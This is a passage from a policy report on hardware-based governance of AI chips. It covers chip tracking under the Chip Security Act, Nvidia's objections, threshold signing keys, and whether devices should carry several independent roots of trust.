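| Guarantee processor | Factories under international oversight | Anyone from the owner to a group of states | Anyone, because the design is public |
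| Security features in AI chips | The chip company | Normally the chip company, possibly the verifier | Verifiers, if the company discloses the design |
| Separate monitors | Suppliers that both sides have vetted | Nobody's, because the monitors only observe | Both sides |

Using several layers is similar to how the nuclear industry prefers to trigger a shutdown from different measurements. If each of the six layers missed a violation half the time, independently of the others, all six would miss it once in 64 cases. If each also raised a false alarm in 2% of inspections, there would be at least one false alarm in about 11% of inspections. That rate is tolerable because a false alarm here should lead to an inquiry rather than a lock-out.

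The layers help protect each other. Secretly altering chips, for example, takes people, and some of them may disclose it. This is a better reason to combine the layers than their independence. Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent", but a government determined to cheat may control both the data centres and their staff, and could try to defeat all the layers at once.

Chip factories are another possible common cause of failure. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that the concentrated supply chain makes chips hard to verify, and that no single technique gives enough protection. If one factory made both the AI chips and the processors that analyse the monitors' data, compromising that factory could undermine several layers of protection.

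### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objection

American legislators have concentrated on where chips are located. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's methods as facility inspections, company assurances, and signals from the chips themselves.

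A trusted server can check such a signal by timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away but never nearer. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, which the root of trust must protect. Anyone who copied the key could have a computer near the server answer for a chip on another continent.

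In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

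On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of bills on chip exports (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed that bill. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would make rules for tracking exported AI chips, either by locating them or by checking inventories. Checking inventories may not need trusted hardware, so the law could take effect without creating a new root of trust.

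Nvidia had objected to stricter controls in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that a built-in switch for disabling chips remotely would create a single point of failure that hostile actors could exploit. Nvidia's main example was the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way for officials to read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip. Nvidia prefers "defense in depth", in which several safeguards protect a system so that no single vulnerability can bring it down.

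Nvidia's objection is sound for a licence system with one issuer, because anyone who stole the issuer's key could unlock every chip, and a failure at the issuer could stop them all. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design, which would remove the secrecy that made the Clipper Chip suspect but not the single point of failure. The objection is much weaker against location reports, which do not stop a chip from working. Nvidia also does not mention that its customers already depend on its own signing keys, because, as Baker and colleagues explain, the company that sells a chip normally decides which system software the chip may run.

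Nvidia has since accepted some tracking. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The software is no longer optional and user-controlled, as Nvidia had recommended in 2025, though it is not a kill switch. An auditor who relies on it has to trust Nvidia both to make the chip and to report on it accurately.

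American requirements would cover only part of the world's AI hardware. Chinese laboratories increasingly run their models on Huawei's chips, and Baker and colleagues include Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing. The world's AI hardware is therefore already diverse, although nobody planned it that way for security. A flaw in Nvidia's root of trust may not exist in Huawei's, but a rule built only into Nvidia's chips would not bind Huawei's customers.

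### From AI chips to all computing devices

These proposals are mainly about large data centres. CNAS would consider limited mechanisms on consumer graphics processors if export controls were extended to those chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that their system could govern only the AI development that needs the most computation, because some people will always have access to computers outside it.

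The case for including every device is that AI needs less computation each year to do the same thing. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today and better methods cut the number sixfold every year. After five years, one or two of the same chips would be enough. By Petrie and Aarne's estimate, governed chips might only just have replaced the old ones in advanced data centres by then.

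Aarne and Petrie reply that whoever has the most computing power will still have the most capable models, and can use them to defend against weaker ones. Governing the most advanced AI at any given time would then be enough. This works if defences keep improving as fast as the models, but is less reassuring if some fixed ability, such as designing a dangerous virus, has no good defence.

They do consider adding controls to powerful consumer chips if small amounts of computing became a serious threat. They conclude that this would probably not be worthwhile, because nobody could recall the uncontrolled chips that people already own. They suggest a milder measure, a small tax on general-purpose chips, so that more consumer devices would make it difficult to run arbitrary software, as game consoles do. They also argue that enforcement should apply only to specialised AI chips, and not to personal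 communication devices, to limit the abuse of power.

Little has been written about governing consumer devices through hardware. Aarne and Petrie spend only a few paragraphs on consumer chips, and their sketch of two processors is for AI hardware. Anyone who wanted to govern phones, cars and laptops this way would still have to work out most of the design, including who would license and update them.

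CNAS expects cooperation to be manageable because a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips. Ordinary processors come from many more companies and from older factories. Each of these companies would have to build the trusted part correctly and protect its keys for decades, and at least one computer manufacturer has already lost a Secure Boot key.

Long device lifetimes are a further difficulty. AI chips become outdated within a few years, but a car or hospital scanner may outlast its maker's support. If it locked after three months without an update, it could stop working because its maker had closed. Updates can also fail, as the Secure Boot key changes did on about 3% of Linux machines. At that rate, about 30 million of every billion devices would stop working, though routine updates should fail less often.

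A shared flaw would also do more harm. Nvidia lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars among the products that contain its graphics processors, and a lock-out in these could endanger lives. Repairs would also be more expensive, since replacing a $50 part in five billion devices would cost $250 billion before labour, about twice the estimate for four million AI chips.

False approvals would also become harder to tolerate. A limit on training with thousands of chips can still work if a few owners defeat the controls on theirs. But if a single laptop were enough to do something catastrophic, the rule would fail as soon as one person defeated the controls or found an old laptop without them. The hardware would therefore have to be nearly perfect under the same conditions that would justify governing every device.

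## Whether governed devices should have several independent roots of trust

Anyone who wants hardware to enforce rules has to plan for the failure of its root of trust. Adding more roots is one way, but there are cheaper ones, and extra roots may reduce one kind of failure while making another more common.

### Five arrangements

The simplest arrangement puts the same root of trust in every device and gives one organisation the signing key. That organisation can split the key among several holders so that none can sign alone. In a mixed fleet, different devices have different roots. Under joint approval, every device contains several roots, which vote. The last arrangement keeps the same root in every device, but inspectors check its reports by other means, such as power meters and network monitors.

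| Arrangement | If a thief steals one key or share | If one root has a design flaw | Who can stop a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| One root | Every device accepts forged approvals | Every device is exposed | The key's owner |
| One root, split key | Nothing happens until the thief has enough shares | Every device is exposed | Enough holders who refuse to sign |
| Mixed fleet | One family of devices accepts forgeries | One family is exposed | The owner of that family's key |
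| Joint approval, two of three | Nothing happens until a second root fails | Nothing happens until a second root fails | Any two roots |
| One root, outside checks | Every device accepts forgeries, but inspectors may notice | Every device is exposed, but inspectors may notice | The key's owner, unless the root only reports |

Some devices already contain several roots of trust "for specialized needs", according to Google (2025). If each root does a separate job, such as one protecting the start-up process and another protecting passwords, they don't provide joint approval, because neither checks the other's decisions.

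### How to split a signing key

A threshold signature is one that a group can make only if enough of its members take part. The version below uses Schnorr signatures, a common type whose arithmetic is simple enough to divide among the members. Suppose the secret key is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to sign.

1. A dealer picks a straight line that has height 7 at zero, such as y = 7 + 3x. The holders receive its heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line, and so the key.
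2. Holders 1 and 2 could calculate the key as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. They don't, because whoever did the sum would then know it.
3. Instead, each picks a secret random number, say 4 and 6, and publishes a disguised version that nobody can reverse.
4. Both calculate a number from the message and the disguised values, say 5. A different message would give a different number.
5. Holder 1 works out 4 + 5 × (2 × 10) = 104, and holder 2 works out 6 + 5 × (−13) = −59. They publish only these results.
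6. The results add up to 45. One person with the key 7 and the random number 10 would have got the same answer, 10 + 5 × 7.

The device checks this result against an ordinary public key, and the check doesn't show how many people signed. Real keys are numbers with dozens of digits, and the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so one share reveals nothing about the key. Real protocols also add steps to stop a dishonest holder from manipulating the result.

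*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes a design that removes the dealer, who would otherwise know the whole key. Each chip generates its own share and publishes a fingerprint of the matching public value before any chip reveals its public value. Without the fingerprints, the last chip could wait to see the others' values and then choose one that gave it control of the combined key.

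Faulty or sabotaged chips are a practical threat to keys. Researchers broke 184 keys from Taiwan's digital identity certificates because some smart cards generated poor random numbers. If several chips contribute to a key, one good random number is enough to make the combined key unpredictable.

To test the design, Mavroudis and colleagues built a board with 120 smart-card chips. A signature took about half a second however many chips shared the key, and with the chips in groups of three, the board made 77 signatures a second. At that rate, two boards could renew the licences of a billion devices every three months. Splitting the key therefore costs little compared with putting extra hardware in every device.

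The organisation still has to choose how many holders must sign. If all three must, a thief who controls two of them cannot sign, but any one holder can block a signature. If two are enough, the system can withstand one compromised holder or one refusal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes the same kind of arrangement for frontier training runs, so that no single party could start one.

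A split key protects against theft and a rogue holder. It does not protect against a flaw in the devices that check the signature, because an attacker who can skip the check does not need a signature. The signing side can also fail. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that an error in the code on all the chips would undermine the system, and that malicious software on an authorised computer could have the chips sign anything without learning the key.

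### An illustration with three roots

The numbers in this example are invented, to show how the arrangements compare and not how often real roots fail. Suppose each of three roots has a 10% chance of a flaw of its own that breaks it. There is also a 2% chance of a shared flaw that breaks all three, perhaps in a library they have in common. A broken root can approve what it should refuse or refuse what it should approve. The chance that any given root fails is

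2% + 98% × 10% = 11.8%.

The same method gives the other figures. For example, all three fail with probability 2% + 98% × 0.1%, or 2.1%.

| Rule | Chance of false approval | Chance of lock-out |
|---|---|---|
| One root decides | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| All three must approve | 2.1% | 28.6% |
| Two of three must approve | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Any one may approve | 28.6% | 2.1% |

Requiring approval from two of three roots makes both false approval and lock-out less likely than relying on a single root. Requiring all three lowers the chance of false approval by another 2.6 percentage points but raises the chance of lock-out by 23.8 points, because one broken root is enough to stop the device. The stricter rule is therefore better only if a false approval is at least nine times as bad as a lock-out. That could be true of a data centre that might train a dangerous model, but for a hospital scanner the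 lock-out is probably worse.

A mixed fleet loses every device only if all three roots fail, which has a 2.1% chance of happening. But there is a 28.6% chance that at least one root is broken, and someone who wants to evade the rules can move the work to the devices that use it. A mixed fleet therefore protects society against losing all its computers at once, but it is worse than a single root if the rule is meant to stop even one forbidden training run.

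The results depend heavily on how much the roots have in common. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that each root has a 2% chance of its own flaw and the shared flaw has a 10% chance, a single root still fails 11.8% of the time, but a two-out-of-three scheme fails 10.1% of the time, so the two extra roots are hardly worth adding. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that programmers working separately do make the same mistakes, and nobody can tell beforehand which of the two cases is closer to the truth.

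Adding more roots can lower the chance of either failure, but never below the 2% chance of a shared flaw. With five roots and the original numbers, requiring three approvals lowers it from 4.7% to 2.8%.

Cheaper measures can provide much of the same benefit. If stolen keys account for half of each root's own 10% risk, and splitting the key removes that half, a single root's failure rate drops from 11.8% to 6.9%. If outside inspectors then catch half of the remaining false approvals, 3.5% go undetected, a lower rate than with two-out-of-three approval. The lock-out rate would still be 6.9% if the chip needed permission to run, but a chip that only reports can't lock anyone out.

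### Checking one root from outside

External checks can work even if a device's root of trust is flawed, because they do not depend on it. Baker and colleagues include two kinds of external device in their six layers of verification, and point out that some versions could be added to AI chips already in use. A party that buys its own checking equipment can also avoid suppliers it distrusts. It could run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers and compare the answers, which would reveal a back door in one unless the others had a matching one. This approach applies design diversity to a few inspection machines rather than to millions of chips.

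External devices have access to less information than the chip itself. A monitor on the connections between AI servers would receive enough data to fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds, so it would have to store only samples or analyse the data as it arrived. Working out from those samples which program the servers ran is an unsolved problem.

Outside checks are also hard to extend to ordinary devices. They suit a few large data centres, where inspectors can install and watch equipment such as tamper-proof power meters, but putting a meter on every laptop would be impractical. Baker and colleagues warn that if people could break the rules with thousands of scattered consumer devices, both the on-chip and the external technical layers would lose their value, although whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might still notice.

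### What extra roots would cost

Evaluation may be the largest cost. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC attacked chips containing OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, before Google put them into servers and laptops. The institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several measures to harden the design. NCC Group (2023) reviewed another open design, Caliptra, to check, among other things, whether an attacker could make a measurement disappear undetected. A device with three roots would need three such evaluations, plus a fourth for the part that counts the votes. Mavroudis and colleagues call official certification a serious bottleneck for new chip designs, and avoided it by using chips that were already certified.

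European rules may limit how much certification a root of trust adds for the rest of the chip. lowRISC, which supports OpenTitan's development, reports that under European Commission guidance, adding a high-security root of trust to a complex chip does not automatically move the whole chip into a stricter product class.

Chip area matters less, at least for large processors. According to an engineer cited in SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, the Caliptra block takes up well under one square millimetre with a fairly modern manufacturing process. Three such blocks would occupy less than 0.4% of an 800-square-millimetre AI chip, but they might occupy around half of a five-square-millimetre chip in a cheap sensor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that protecting a chip against attackers who measure its power use or emissions also takes area, power and design effort, which the governance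 proposals mostly leave out.

A verifier that deals with several roots must be able to read all their reports. Birkholz and colleagues wrote their attestation architecture to be neutral between processor types. They work for organisations that include Microsoft, Intel and Huawei, so even companies from rival countries can agree on the general form of the exchange. However, their document is informational and doesn't set a standard. The original plan for the work also left out the expected measurements and the manufacturers' statements vouching for their devices, both of which a verifier needs. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* shows that a common wrapper for all these messages was still a draft in late 2025.

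With a common format, a verifier doesn't have to write separate software for each root, but somebody still has to supply and update the expected values. If each of three roots has four supported firmware versions, the verifier needs 12 sets of values. If one device contains all three roots, engineers have 64 combinations of versions to test.

Updates to each root can also fail separately. About 3% of Linux machines missed at least one of the Secure Boot key changes described earlier. If each of three roots missed an update that often, independently of the others, 8.7% of devices would have at least one outdated root. If all three roots had to agree, those devices might all stop. If two were enough, about 0.3% of devices might stop.

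Designers must also decide what a device does when its roots disagree. If it locks, anyone who can disrupt one root can stop the device. A majority vote avoids this with three roots but not with two. Some disagreements will be harmless, as some are among Ethereum's clients. The device could therefore keep working under its last permission for a few days while somebody investigates, although this would also give an attacker those few days to use it.

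The device has to compare the roots' decisions rather than their signatures, because a Schnorr signature contains a random number and two honest roots will usually produce different signatures on the same statement. A root that wrongly refuses is at least noticeable, and Mavroudis and colleagues point out that chips that deny service are easier to find and replace than chips that quietly leak secrets.

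### One open design or several closed ones?

OpenTitan and Caliptra address the danger of a bad root differently, by publishing one design for everyone to improve. Google and its partners spent seven years on OpenTitan. Nuvoton makes the first chip, which is now in Chromebooks on sale, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). Caliptra is a smaller block that companies build into data-centre processors and other components.

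Caliptra's developers chose uniformity. A Hot Chips (2023) presentation criticized the industry for having many roots of trust with many deficiencies. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification tells companies to adopt the published hardware design and firmware "as-is, without modification". This saves each company from repeating the same work and lets all of them benefit when a reviewer finds a mistake. It would also put any mistake that reviewers miss into every chip that uses Caliptra, and nobody could patch it later if it were in read-only memory.

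In the three-root illustration, one open design would have to fail less than 4.7% of the time to beat a two-out-of-three arrangement of closed designs. Its designers would therefore have to reduce the chance that it has a flaw of its own from 10% to about 2.8%. Years of public review might achieve that, but there is no failure data to show whether they do.

Outsiders also can't tell how independent closed designs are. Even the two open designs overlap, since lowRISC reports that Caliptra already reuses parts of OpenTitan. A device that combined them for diversity would contain some of the same circuits twice, much as Chrome and Firefox both included libwebp. But with open designs, a reviewer can find the overlap and judge how much it matters.

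Publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. The Caliptra specification leaves manufacturing, physical integration and certification to others. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust on a chip could be a decoy, with the real control elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes supply-chain sabotage as the more serious threat from states, because a back door inserted at the factory can spread through a whole production run.

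Having several factories make the same open design would help against sabotage during manufacture. But Mavroudis and colleagues note that using different factories doesn't protect against attacks on the design if the chips share a designer. The approach is still a sensible compromise, since it needs only one thorough design review and doesn't depend on a single factory. Inspectors would have to check samples from each factory, though.

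Caliptra also has a limited form of joint approval, in which both the chip's vendor and its owner have to sign the firmware. If the owner's key is fixed in the chip, firmware with only the vendor's signature will not start. This protects an owner such as a cloud company from a careless or dishonest vendor. It would serve a regulator less well, because the regulator wants to control the owner's behaviour, and an owner who can withhold a signature can refuse an update that closes a loophole. One circuit checks both signatures, so a flaw in it would defeat both checks.

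### Two signature algorithms in one root

A root of trust can also fail because someone finds a mathematical weakness in its signature algorithm. HAWK, which researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute CWI helped design, was a candidate for an American standard for quantum-resistant signatures. It had come through two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. A researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography gave the model occasional guidance.

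The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest key size, it cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, or by a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, but doubling the key size to restore the original security would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from the competition on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

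Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the withdrawal harmed no users. If manufacturers had already put it in the read-only memory of a billion devices as the only accepted signature algorithm, there might have been no way to replace it. A second algorithm is therefore more valuable in hardware than in ordinary software, where a patch can change the algorithm.

Caliptra's certificates already carry two signatures, one from an established method based on elliptic curves and one from ML-DSA, a newer method meant to resist quantum computers. A forger has to break both if the verifier requires both. If either signature were enough, the forger could attack the weaker one, so adding the second algorithm would weaken security. The main drawback is size, because an ML-DSA signature at Caliptra's security level takes about 4,600 bytes, while an elliptic-curve signature takes 96.

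Combining two algorithms gives much protection only if they rest on different mathematics. Both HAWK and ML-DSA rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic says its attack exploits a symmetry specific to HAWK and doesn't affect other lattice schemes, but a more general discovery might affect several of them. Combining ML-DSA with an elliptic-curve scheme is therefore better than combining it with another lattice scheme, at least until quantum computers can break elliptic-curve schemes.

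### Equipment that rivals can both trust

The roots considered so far fail by accident or because of an outside attacker. Between rival states, the maker of a root may be the attacker. A state that builds the root for its own chips could include a way around the rules. Its government would decide whether to do so, so a fixed probability such as 10% doesn't apply. Its rivals would have good reason to reject the chips' reports. They would also hesitate to use the root themselves, in case it let the maker switch off their computers.

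Open designs only partly answer this concern. CHIPS Alliance's slides from 2025 show that Caliptra's technical committee consists of AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and that it decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Anyone may contribute, but three American companies can settle a disputed point, which may not reassure the Chinese government. Aarne and Petrie note the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that countries develop a new design together and justify every choice to one another, so that a strange choice without a good reason would stand out. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint development may give a rival a chance to hide a back door.

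Arms-control researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. Before an owner dismantles a nuclear warhead, inspectors can measure its radiation to confirm that it is genuine, but the full measurement would reveal how the weapon works. They therefore need a machine that takes the measurement and shows only "pass" or "fail". The host has to be sure that the machine leaks no secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that the host has not rigged it. Glaser says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who builds the machine and controls the inspection can make it show "pass" on demand.

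After about thirty years of research, no machine had satisfied both sides. Kütt and Glaser (2019) attribute this to a lack of trust in the electronics. Their paper, *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, describes a prototype built from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, with two extra circuit cards and a standard radiation detector. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502's circuits and rebuilt it transistor by transistor, so it would be hard to hide anything in it. Its designers in the 1970s also could not have planned to cheat in an inspection that didn't yet exist.

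The prototype sorted the radiation into 12 energy bands and compared the result with that of a reference object. Each measurement took two to three minutes. Kütt and Glaser tested it 150 times on a matching object and 150 times on one with a weak extra source of radiation, and the results for the two were clearly different. They used small laboratory sources instead of warheads, so the experiment shows that an old computer can do the calculation, but not that two governments would accept it.

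This method relies on simplicity where others hope to rely on diversity. Both sides get one machine that they can understand completely, instead of two complicated machines that check each other. The method suits a job as small as comparing 12 numbers, but a one-megahertz processor could not keep up with the data passing through an AI server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that even modern open-source processors are far slower than the best AI hardware. The paper says it is unclear what would give rivals confidence in the hardware of a shared data centre, and that finding an answer might take years of joint work.

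But a root of trust does not have to do the AI chip's calculations. Much of its work is checking signatures and storing measurements, which a small, slow and well-understood circuit could handle. Keeping that circuit as simple as possible would help any of the five arrangements and might do more for mutual trust than a second complicated root.

If two blocs cannot agree on a single root, they can use the device that Aarne and Petrie sketched, which has a security processor from each. But this lets each bloc turn off the other's computers, perhaps in a crisis. If they add a third root from a neutral country and require two approvals, neither bloc can do this alone, but a bloc that secretly controlled the neutral country's root would have a majority. Both arrangements are easier to accept if the roots only report and a disagreement between them leads to an inspection.

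### Should the law require several roots?

The best argument for a legal requirement is that the market probably won't provide several roots on its own. Secure Boot's specification allowed many, but nearly everyone still used Microsoft's keys because it was convenient. As Geer said of Windows, a company that adopts the common platform keeps the savings and passes part of the risk to others. The requirement would also have to come early, because nobody can add a second root to chips already in use, and a replacement supplier has to exist before the first root fails. If lawmakers waited for proof of a shared flaw, their rules would cover only the next generation of devices, and the flawed ones would stay in use for years.

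Requiring several independent roots of trust could also make an international agreement possible. If each country required only a domestic root, devices would differ between countries, but every government would control the evidence about itself. Requiring a foreign or neutral root in the largest AI data centres might be the only way to get rivals to accept one another's reports.

However, regulators can easily count the roots of trust in a device but can't easily measure how independent they are. A company could meet a requirement for three by buying from three suppliers that all use the same open-source circuits, cryptographic library and factory. Regulators could demand an account of everything the roots share, as nuclear regulators do for safety systems, but they would need experts to check it and would have to compete with the companies for them.

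A third root added only because the law requires it may also be a bad one. In the illustration, suppose two good roots exist and a hurried supplier produces a third with a 30% chance of its own flaw. In a mixed fleet, adding it raises the chance that an evader can find a broken family from 20.6% to 44.4%. The bad root does less harm if every device has all three roots and requires approval from two. The chance of failure is then 8.3%, which is higher than the 4.7% with three good roots but still lower than with one good root alone. A law that requires several roots should therefore require joint approval within the same device, at least where the aim is to stop evasion.

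One can also object to requiring roots of trust in personal devices at all. Three roots that all enforce a rule can still stop people from using their own computers, and making that system more reliable also makes it more useful to a government that wants to abuse it. Requiring diversity by law could make a doubtful system look safe enough to build.

For AI chips that only report on their use, a law could require one open and very simple root of trust rather than three, along with a split signing key, two unrelated signature algorithms and outside checks. These measures are fairly cheap, and none makes a lock-out much more likely, because the chip keeps working whatever its root reports. The decision is harder for chips that need permission to run. Requiring two of three roots to agree would be worth the cost in large data centres if three sufficiently independent roots existed, but OpenTitan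 and Caliptra already share parts, and nobody has shown that a third design would fail independently of both. Until someone does, a law that made AI chips depend on such permission would be premature. The case for such a law is even weaker for phones, cars and medical devices because of the risk of lock-out.
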